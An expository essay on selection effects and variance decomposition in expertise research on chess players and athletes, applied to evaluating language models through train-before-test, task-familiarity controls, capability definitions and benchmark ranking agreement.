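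Bilalić and his colleagues then looked separately at the 23 strongest players, all boys who regularly took part in competitions. Their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the other children. Within this group, IQ correlated −0.51 with chess rating, so the boys with lower IQs tended to have higher ratings. With so few boys, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.76 and −0.12. On the chess test that all the children took, the boys' scores correlated −0.21 with IQ, which is not significantly different from zero.

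Range restriction can account for only part of this change. If a group has a narrower spread on some trait, the expected correlation is

r_restricted = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread in the selected group divided by the spread in the full group. The standard deviation of IQ, a common measure of spread, was 16.7 points among all 57 children and 12 among the elite boys, so u is 0.72. The formula then lowers the correlation from 0.55 to 0.43. It would never turn a positive correlation negative, however small u became.

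The way boys reached the elite group helps explain why the brighter ones had lower ratings. A child of average intelligence who reaches competition standard has probably practised a great deal, while a very bright child may get there with less practice. Children with neither advantage don't reach the group. The correlation between IQ and practice was 0.44 among all 57 children but −0.44 among the elite boys. Practice was the best predictor of rating, so having practised less held the brighter boys back. When Bilalić and his colleagues allowed for practice, the negative link between IQ and rating shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

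This is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which selecting people by a result makes the causes of that result appear negatively related. In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey gives the example of volleyball players. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but a short person who can't jump rarely plays competitive volleyball, so shorter players tend to jump higher.

In principle, researchers can reverse the range-restriction formula to estimate the correlation in the full population if they know how much the trait varies among all candidates, including those who weren't selected. *Methodological Issues in Soccer Talent Identification Research* notes that such corrections have proved difficult in studies of young athletes.

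### Are the best performers late bloomers?

The largest recent study of elite performers has the same problem. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. Its co-authors include Hambrick and Macnamara, the leading critics of the deliberate-practice view. The review concludes that the very best adults had generally been less successful when young than the adults who peaked just below them.

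A group of 508 world-class athletes had performed worse as teenagers than 420 athletes who peaked at national level. The world-class athletes had also practised their main sport less and other sports more. These differences were moderate, at around half a standard deviation. Among junior athletes the pattern was reversed, and those who specialised early tended to be more successful. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated an average of 62 points lower at age 14 than players who later ranked fourth to tenth, but ended up 48 points higher. The chess comparison involves only 24 players.

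Güllich and his colleagues suggest that trying several fields helps people find one that suits them, makes them better learners, or protects them from injury and burnout. They recommend that youth programmes allow time for other disciplines and stop selecting children on early results.

They claim that international-level juniors and international-level adults are nearly 90% different people. Only 18% of the juniors reached that level as adults, and only 28% of the adults had reached it as juniors. For every 100 such juniors, the 18 who succeed as adults make up 28% of the adult group, so that group contains about 64 people. The two groups together have about 146 members, of whom 12% belong to both and 88% to only one.

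Early success can still be an excellent sign of adult success despite that low overlap. Fewer than 1% of young athletes reach an international junior championship, and Güllich and his colleagues calculate that the odds of reaching a senior one are about 49 times higher for those who do than for everyone else. Most adult champions still come from the other 99% because that group is so much larger. Among athletes already in serious competition, early results are much less predictive. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance*, a meta-analysis of Olympic sports, reports a weak positive correlation between junior and senior performance, averaging 0.148.

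Critics soon argued that the negative link at the very top was a product of selection. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compared it to the success of short players in the NBA, who are good despite their height. The researcher Michel Nivard, whom Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes, called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". An invented population of 10,000 young athletes shows how this can happen and what it requires:

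| | Early stars | Others | Early stars' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young athletes | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| World-class adults | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All national-class adults | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| National-class adults who stay in the sport | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In this population, early stars are six times as likely as the others to become world-class. If researchers compare the 50 world-class adults with all 400 national-class ones, early success still looks like an advantage, since 40% of the world-class adults and 25% of the national-class ones had been stars. But sponsors might prefer former stars, leading two thirds of the national-class athletes without early success to quit before anyone studies them. Half of the remaining national-class athletes would then be former stars, compared with 40% of the world-class ones. Early success would look like a handicap at the top, even though it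 helped everyone who had it.

The review defines the groups in its main comparisons by adult level, and selecting people on adult performance alone would not have produced the reversal. A reader's comment on The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* says that Güllich and his colleagues selected people on both early and adult performance, which would have produced it. In this simple form, the criticism seems mistaken. A later comment there proposes, as a remedy, starting with elite adults and looking back at their early years, which is close to what the review did. Hidden filters, such as who can afford to continue, remain a concern because they are hard to rule out using records that contain only people who continued.

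Güllich and his colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) explains a negative link between early and adult performance, or predictors with opposite signs for juniors and adults. They are right that a narrow range would only weaken a positive link. But selection that depends on several things at once can reverse a positive link, and their reply doesn't address this.

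The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* examines that possibility using simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics. Selection alone could make predictors weaken or change sign among the elite, and the result depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined "elite". Güllich and his colleagues may still be right about late bloomers, but the pattern they found might appear even if early success and specialised practice helped at every level, so it is a weak basis for telling young athletes to practise their main sport less. Better evidence would come from following everyone who takes up a sport, including those who quit, or from randomly assigning some youth squads to a broader programme.

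## Which of these methods carry over to AI models?

Experiments carry over to AI models better than studies of existing performers do. Researchers can copy a model exactly and choose what to train each copy on, which they can't do with people. But correlations among released models are harder to interpret than correlations among people, because the models are few, many are related, and developers have already selected them for good performance.

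Nobody seems to have published a study that applies study designs from deliberate-practice research to AI models, so the matches in this table are inferences from two separate literatures. The nearest link between the two fields may be *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), which compares human and artificial intelligence and concludes that current evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence.

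| Study of people | Counterpart for AI models | Where the match is better | Where it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins who practised different amounts | Copies of one model given different training | The copies start exactly alike, and testers choose their training | The result may hold only for that model |
| Following people for years | Testing versions saved during training | Nobody drops out or misremembers | Often only one training run, and many developers keep the saved versions private |
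| Teaching everyone the same skill | Train-before-test | Every model gets the same examples | Some models have already practised the task |
| Recollections and diaries of practice | Records of training data | The records can be exact | They are often secret, and someone must still decide which data count as practice |
| Correlations among experts | Correlations across a leaderboard | Every model can take every test | The models are few, related and selected |

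### Copies and leaderboards

To explain genetic influence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heredity and Heritability* (2004) describes two hypothetical students, one 6'2" tall and the other 4'2". We could clone both and swap the clones' environments to see how much their genes mattered. This experiment is practical with AI models because anyone who has a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, can duplicate it. Testers can randomly assign the copies to different training, so the amount of practice doesn't depend on a prior inclination to practise, as it may among twins.

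Copies can still end up different after the same training, because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples. In an early experiment, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, 100 times on the same data with different random seeds. The copies were about equally accurate on the kind of text they had trained on, but tests of narrower skills helped predict which would do better on other kinds. A fair comparison therefore needs several copies for each kind of training. A general conclusion also needs more than one base model, and each must be pretrained separately.

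Leaderboards lack these advantages. Models from one developer often share a base or much of their training data, so their scores are not independent. If 30 models come from six families of five, and scores correlate 0.8 within each family, they provide about as much information about average performance as 7 unrelated models (30 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.8).

Leaderboards also resemble samples of elite performers. *Toward a multifactorial model of expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of sports in which practice explained 18% of the variance in performance overall, but only 1% in studies comparing elite athletes with those just below them. Tuning could look equally unimportant among the top ten models, even if none of them would be there without it. Talent can also attract training, as when a music teacher notices a gifted child and takes the child on as a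 pupil. Hambrick and colleagues call this evocative gene–environment correlation. Developers may likewise tune their most promising base models the most, which would make base capability and tuning correlated.

When few models are available, researchers can study a single system across many tasks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) models how a task's features interact with a system's abilities to produce success or failure. For example, if an agent finds food in plain sight but loses it whenever it rolls behind a wall, this suggests that the agent cannot keep track of hidden objects. The paper profiles 68 entrants to a competition based on animal-cognition tests in this way. The approach does not need a population of comparable systems, but it depends on identifying the right task features.

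### Why a variance share says nothing about a single model

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick is no sensible way to divide the credit. Pretraining and tuning are more like the second case.

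Suppose a model's score is its base multiplied by its tuning, where the base is 2 or 4 and the tuning is 1 or 3:

| | Tuning 1 | Tuning 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Base 4 | 4 | 12 |

Going from the lowest score to the highest adds 10 points. As in the earlier example of model size and tuning, the split between base and tuning depends on which change comes first. If we improve the base first, it gets credit for 2 points and tuning for 8. If we tune first, the base gets 6 and tuning 4.

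A variance share avoids the problem of order by averaging over a group, but it then depends on which models are in the group. With one model of each kind, the average score is 6 and the squared distances from it add up to 56. The base accounts for 16 of those units, tuning for 36 and their interaction for 4. The shares change if more of the models have had heavy tuning:

| Group, with both bases equally common | Base | Tuning | Interaction |
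|---|---|---|---|
| Half the models have tuning 3 | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| Nine in ten have tuning 3 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| All have tuning 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The same model scores 12 in all three groups. Going from tuning 1 to tuning 3 always triples a model's score. Tuning's share falls only because fewer models are untuned.

The shares also don't predict how much variance would remain if every model had the same tuning. In the first group, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 14, and the base accounts for 4 of that. The remaining variance would be 9 if every model had tuning 3, and 1 if every model had tuning 1. Lewontin criticised the psychologist Arthur Jensen for using shares of variance to make this kind of prediction about genes and environment.

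Selecting models by score can also create a correlation between base capability and tuning. If a leaderboard leaves out the model that scores 2, the two correlate at −0.5 among the other three models, although they are uncorrelated among all four. Selection likewise produced a negative correlation between intelligence and practice among the elite chess boys.

Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is impossible to assign amounts to them for an individual case. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, disagrees. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative, while everything else stays the same:

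strength = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ the actual cause, C₀ the alternative and W the background conditions. For the model that scores 12, having tuning 3 instead of 1 adds 8 points, given its base. Having base 4 instead of 2 adds 6, given its tuning. These figures measure different comparisons, and they add up to 14, more than the 10-point rise, because each includes the extra gain from having both the higher base and the higher tuning. If the alternative is no base at all, the base is responsible for all 12 points. If the alternative is no tuning at all, the tuning is responsible for all 12. Northcott suspects that people have such alternatives in mind when they call it senseless to divide the credit.

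Northcott seems right that we can measure causes in a single case, and Lewontin that there is no single correct way to divide the result. In practice, the choice of comparison matters most. Northcott imagines a farmer whose plants vary in height mostly because of fertiliser and very little because of breed. The farmer might still do better to buy a new breed if the new fertiliser available is only slightly better than the old one. A developer choosing between more pretraining and more tuning has the same problem.

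That developer needs a table of scores for each combination, like the one above. Biologists call such a table a norm of reaction. Lewontin thought it impossible to make one for complex human traits, because researchers cannot put the same human genotype in several environments. They can do this with fruit flies, and when they measured the survival of different strains at three temperatures, many of the curves crossed, so no strain was best everywhere. Developers can do the same with language models by copying checkpoints, but they have to train and test every combination.

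Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where each cause adds the same amount whatever the level of the other. The invented scores meet this condition if we measure them as ratios, because a better base always doubles the score and heavy tuning always triples it. But the variance shares would still depend on the mix of models, and real benchmark scores rarely follow such a simple rule.

### Is there a line between ability and tuning?

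Pretraining is itself a kind of practice, so base capability and tuning are not as separate as this reasoning assumes. People differ genetically before their first music lesson, whereas a language model has random weights before pretraining and can do nothing useful. Its base capability is therefore closer to a student's schooling than to inborn talent. Developers also now add material that resembles test questions to the pretraining data.

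*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this deliberately. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks, then pretrains on the highest-ranked ones. The researchers used no test questions and removed documents that overlapped with the tests. They trained over 500 models of different sizes to compare ways of choosing data. Models trained on the targeted data matched the results of a strong existing selection method with about half the computing power.

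Selecting pretraining data to resemble the benchmarks used for evaluation gave the best scores on those benchmarks, at some cost to broader abilities. Selecting data to resemble 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the existing method, so some of the benefit was general. Smaller models did best with strictly filtered data and larger models with a more varied selection, so the effect of task-like pretraining data also depends on scale.

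A less deliberate form of tuning is probably common. Developers often choose how to filter web text by training models on the filtered data and comparing their benchmark scores. After enough rounds, this fits the "general" data to the tests to some degree, even though nobody has added practice questions.

Whether training is called pretraining or fine-tuning is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) trained two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text. One version had already had general pretraining, so its neuroscience training counts as fine-tuning. The other started from scratch, so the same training counts as pretraining. On BrainBench, a narrow test of predicting neuroscience results, the first scored 63.5% and the second 63%, while human experts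 scored 63.4%.

Researchers can still separate base capability from task-specific tuning if they define tuning as specific further training applied to a named checkpoint, rather than as a stage of development. They can state the data, method and amount of that training and measure how performance changes. This shows what the training adds to that checkpoint, even if its pretraining data included many similar tasks. To learn what those task-like data contributed, they can pretrain one model with them and another without them. For the largest models, this would require a second pretraining run, so outsiders will rarely see it done.

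This is Northcott's formula applied to training, and it doesn't isolate an ability that exists apart from all practice. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. To estimate what a criminal could get out of a stolen model with a week of fine-tuning, an evaluator doesn't need to know whether the underlying skill came from general text or from practice questions. But that distinction matters for predicting how the model will handle unfamiliar work, because narrow preparation may not transfer.

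### What it means for a model to have a capability

An intervention shows what a model does under certain conditions, but evaluators usually want to know what it can do. Following Noam Chomsky, linguists and psychologists call the underlying ability "competence" and what someone does on a given occasion "performance". *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) illustrates the distinction with the example of Kevin, who is sorting Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may be good at this and still fail in a badly lit room. He may also succeed without the skill if he has memorised the answers for these particular vases.

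Their definition is meant to cover both cases. A model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across many examples of the task, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at the task. Background conditions include the prompt and the method for picking each word from the model's probabilities.

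Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, so the word need not imply a mind. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it would give the same answer if 23 were changed to 24. It was therefore not adding, and its answer is no evidence that it can add. To evaluate a capability, testers run many examples under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that fail this test. They then check whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

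Under this definition, giving two models the same prompt may be unfair if it suits only one of them, so Harding and Sharadin would test each model in the conditions where it does best. The definition also explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests may leave the harmful ability intact, since such training mainly changes how often the model tries.

The test for trying is harder to apply to some tasks, such as translation, than to arithmetic. Almost any change to the text being translated changes the right answer, so there may be no irrelevant details to vary. The definition also requires only that suitable conditions exist, and testers can never try every condition, so success can be much stronger evidence for a capability than failure is against it.

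Fine-tuning is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model and see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training from scratch. If a little fine-tuning produces an ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard the ability was to bring out by the computing power required, but they don't say how much would be too much. Claims about base capability need such a limit, so they should state the training budget.

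### When the test hides the ability

Developmental psychologists have long known that a child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each task in two forms, one more demanding than the other. For example, they either asked a model in words which word was likely to come next in a passage, or measured the probability it gave to the right word. In other tasks, the model either wrote an answer or chose between fixed options.

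Choosing between given answers is easier than writing one freely because it rules out all other continuations. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, a tempting wrong answer 10%, and all other continuations a combined 70%. It will pick the right answer out of the two, but will produce it only one time in five when writing freely.

The gap between the easy and demanding forms tended to be larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank accounted for model family and found a statistically significant interaction between size and form in three of the four areas tested, though only narrowly for judging grammar. They also tested one model at 10 points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the easy forms. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small base model and a large one, and tuning that only teaches the small model to follow the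 test's format may look like a gain in the skill itself.

Less demanding tests can mislead in the other direction. The fourth area used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither. Comparing only the right and tempting answers therefore made the models look better at reasoning than they probably were.

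Those models are now old and small, but later work addresses the same problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task only if the model's chance of success exceeds a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a consistent pattern across groups of similar questions, since a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

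*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses interventions to study models that handle both images and text. It measures how often a model succeeds at a task with no help, when given the correct results of the earlier steps, and when given false results. Suppose a model has to read two numbers from a chart and add them. If it succeeds 40% of the time alone and 95% of the time when given the right numbers, most of its failures come from reading the chart.

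The same approach could help with the K2 Team's model. After fine-tuning, its score on command-line tasks rose sharply and its badly formatted replies almost disappeared. Testers could take the model from before that fine-tuning, automatically correct the format of its rejected replies, and let it continue the task. If its score rose nearly as much, the model could already produce most of the right commands without fine-tuning.

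## What happens when every model gets the same training before the test?

Automatically correcting badly formatted replies works only if testers already know that format is the problem. Train-before-test, which gives every model the same task training before the test, is a more general remedy. In three studies it removed most of some models' apparent lead over others. However, the studies used fairly small open models, and the result depends on what the shared training contains.

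### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of how a benchmark will test the model. A developer might add task-like data to pretraining, choose data by benchmark scores, or rewrite web text as quizzes. These practices aren't cheating, and they differ from contamination, where the test questions themselves get into the training data, because a model can become much better at multiple-choice tests without seeing any questions from the one it will take.

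Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics. The host, Mexico City, is 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, so they would give every model the same training before the test.

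The procedure needs a benchmark with training examples that are separate from its test questions. Testers fine-tune copies of each model on the same examples, compare them on another set of held-back questions, and keep the best version before running the test. Zhang and colleagues put each model through up to 50,000 examples five times, at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. If a model did not improve, which was rare and happened mostly with very small models, they reported its untuned score.

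### Why newer models looked better

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two popular benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K has multi-step school maths problems. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining.

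Newer models might score higher just because their developers spent more on them, so the comparison has to allow for computing power. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, in arithmetic operations. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10²². The researchers then fitted this formula:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. Small models do no better than that, and c_e is the value of log C at which models start to beat it. The "max" keeps the first term at zero until that point, after which accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

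Suppose α is 0.15, c_e is 22, θ is 0.07 and logarithms are to base 10. An older model with 10²³ operations of pretraining would score 0.25 + 0.15, or 40%, and a newer model with the same amount of pretraining would score 47%. The formula is crude because it gives every newer model the same bonus, even models too small to beat guessing. Even so, the formula accounted for over 90% of the variance in accuracy on both benchmarks.

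Before fine-tuning, newer models outscored older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models improved far more, often rising from chance-level scores to clearly better ones, which suggests that the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

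The learning rate might have suited the older models better, so the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates for MMLU and left the older models' rate unchanged. The estimated gap only moved from half a point in the older models' favour to half a point in the newer models' favour. The researchers also divided the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal training removed that lead too. The date is probably just a rough marker of which developers had trained on the test task.

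Qwen 1.5 models had looked far better than Llama 2 and Pythia models with the same compute, but after equal training the three families followed much the same curve. On MMLU, models moved an average of 4.8 places in the ranking, and one moved 16. After equal training, the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute had improved since November 2023 by only a sixth to a fifth as much as it first appeared.

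Equal training also brought out abilities in models that had seemed too small to have them. Among the older models, training on 64,000 examples lowered the compute needed to beat guessing on MMLU from about 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. Researchers use the term "emergence" for abilities that seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale, but on MMLU at least some of that jump came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

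### Creating the gap, then removing it

The comparison of older and newer models depends on training choices that developers often did not disclose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore took the larger of the older models and fine-tuned one copy of each on the task data, leaving a second copy unchanged, so that the copies differed only in task training. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead over the older ones. After both sets received the full task training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

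After train-before-test, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and the formula then accounted for 99% of the variance on MMLU. This rules out the possibility that the procedure passed this test by making all models look alike. But the experiment doesn't show whether subtler differences would survive, such as the benefit of cleaner pretraining data at the same compute.

Newer models might also have memorised the test questions. To examine this, the researchers used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Testers normally score these in what is known as cloze form. They measure how probable the model finds the text of each answer after the question, and count the most probable as its choice. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model has to pick a letter. The researchers tried both formats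 with the same questions:

| Gap between newer and older models, in points | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze form | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Lettered options | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lettered options, after equal training | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle row are statistically significant. Models that had memorised the answers would probably have done better in both formats. When the researchers put MMLU itself into cloze form, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points, so they had become better at choosing the letter of the right answer but had learned little more about the subjects than older models with the same compute.

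This experiment reused the training data chosen for MMLU, which only had to match the new tests in the kind of question, not the subject, but even that match can fail. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, equal training reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the training questions had four options. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options as well, equal training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the lead fell only from 1.6 points to 1.3. The researchers suspect that their training data did not fit these problems well, but the newer models may also be slightly better at hard maths.

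### Do benchmarks agree about which model is better?

If task practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks rank models differently, because each model will have practised more for some tests than others. Zhang and colleagues checked this by tuning 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 tuned models.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the number of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, so if two benchmarks agree on five of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Across all pairs of benchmarks, the average tau was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal training, which means the average share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed fell from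 about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had been an outlier with an average tau of 0.23, rose to 0.74.

The scores also became easier to summarise with one number per model. Each model has 24 scores, and principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of them that varies most across models. This first component accounted for 70% of the variance before equal training and 86% after it. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Psychologists call a dimension like this a general factor. Here it rises with pretraining compute, but Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, leaves open what it consists of, since data quality and model design also play a part.

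The base models seem to have been in much the same order before the shared training, which suggests that the training did not create the agreement in rankings. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study was released. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had already had instruction training, the average was only 0.51, probably because that training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

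That result may not extend to open-ended work, because all but two of the 24 benchmarks had the models choose between given answers. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU correlate only weakly with how well they do on open-ended tasks after post-training. It attributes this to the tests' focus on recalling knowledge instead of producing good responses.

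A larger reservation concerns the range of models. Among those with published training data, the largest pretraining budget was more than 5,000 times the smallest, and almost any sensible test would put the strongest of them above the weakest. This is range restriction in reverse, since an unusually wide range makes agreement look strong. When Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

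| Parameters | Average tau, as released | Average tau, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Giving every model the same training before the test made benchmarks agree more at every model size. But among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still disagreed about which model was better in 36% of pairs. This matters because people usually choose between models of similar size. Some of that disagreement is noise, because similar models have similar scores.

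The choice of benchmarks also favoured the method a little. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve on them with training, so the results cover only benchmarks on which training works. Even without training, putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the full improvement.

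### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Many benchmarks come with no training examples, so testers must find their own, and their choice can affect scores more than the differences between models they want to measure. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned copies of one small maths model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four reasoning datasets. The copies' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, differed by more than 16 points. All four datasets were reasonable choices, so a model's potential on a task depends on the training data used.

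Wang and Heckel avoid that choice by using reinforcement learning on the test questions without the answers. Their method first trains the model on a single question with a known answer to teach it the format. The model then writes 32 answers to each test question, and the training rewards the most common one. If 20 of the 32 answers to a problem are "12", the training makes "12" more likely, whether or not it is right, so the model becomes more consistent.

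Practising on the test questions could still inflate the scores. To check, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and found almost the same accuracy on both halves. Changing the single worked question moved the score by less than a point. The method also raised the correlation between models' results on GSM8K and another maths test from 0.58 to 0.91.

Giving every model the same practice before the test nearly erased the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained heavily on mathematics, and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the same practice, the base model beat several of them. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on solutions written by a much stronger model and kept its lead. It had probably gained something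 from those solutions that brief practice could not supply.

The 27-point figure comes mostly from the papers that introduced each model, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores in their own set-up, so some of the gap may come from differences in prompts and settings. Their results for a Llama model also suggest this. The base model went from a published 0.6% on MATH500 to 40.5% after practice, while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. A score of 0.6% looks more like the model failing to give answers in the required form than being unable to do maths. The fine-tuned version's drop means either that the test conditions differed or that the extra practice did some harm.

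Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. However, their practice stage was itself reinforcement learning on maths problems. The results show that the base model can quickly reach the level of the fine-tuned versions, which is good evidence about its base capability, but not that it could already reason as well before the practice. Whether it could is central to a wider dispute over what reinforcement learning adds.

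The method is most useful where training data are expensive. MIMIC-CDM is a benchmark of clinical cases in which the model must diagnose a patient from their history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. It has no training set, and building one would require doctors to label cases. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% as released, worse than random guessing, and 42.3% after the practice. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors.

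That comparison favours the models, because they were trained on the benchmark's own cases and received all the information at once. Doctors have to decide which tests to order, and Wang and Heckel did not try the version of the benchmark that requires models to do the same.

On the clinical cases, the method failed for one small model when the researchers skipped the worked example. Because the training rewarded the most common answer, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Majority voting also suits few tasks outside maths and multiple choice. Wang and Heckel do not recommend it for code, because two correct programs can look quite different, and they have not tried it on agents.

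### Is the same training equally good for every model?

Identical training can suit one model and harm another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning at the standard learning rate made several models worse, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models, so they used a lower rate for those. Zhang and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates for each model and benchmark. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean that models given "the same training" were trained on the same examples, though not always with the same settings.

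The amount of training matters too, because earlier practice stops affecting scores only once more practice no longer helps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the older models' catching up with the newer ones as evidence of enough training. This is only partial evidence, because the older models would also have caught up if they had slightly higher base capability and the newer ones still had some advantage from practice.

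*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, treats the amount as something to measure. Its authors fine-tune each base model on the same data, test it at several points along the way, and fit a line:

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here s is the score after N units of training data, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Two invented models show why one comparison may not be enough:

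| Training data | Model with b = 50, k = 5 | Model with b = 40, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| N₀ | 50 | 40 |
| 10 × N₀ | 55 | 50 |
| 100 × N₀ | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 × N₀ | 65 | 70 |

A tester who stopped at ten times N₀ would prefer the model that eventually scores lower. The straight line is an approximation, since scores can't exceed 100%, but reporting b and k gives readers much more information than a single score after training.

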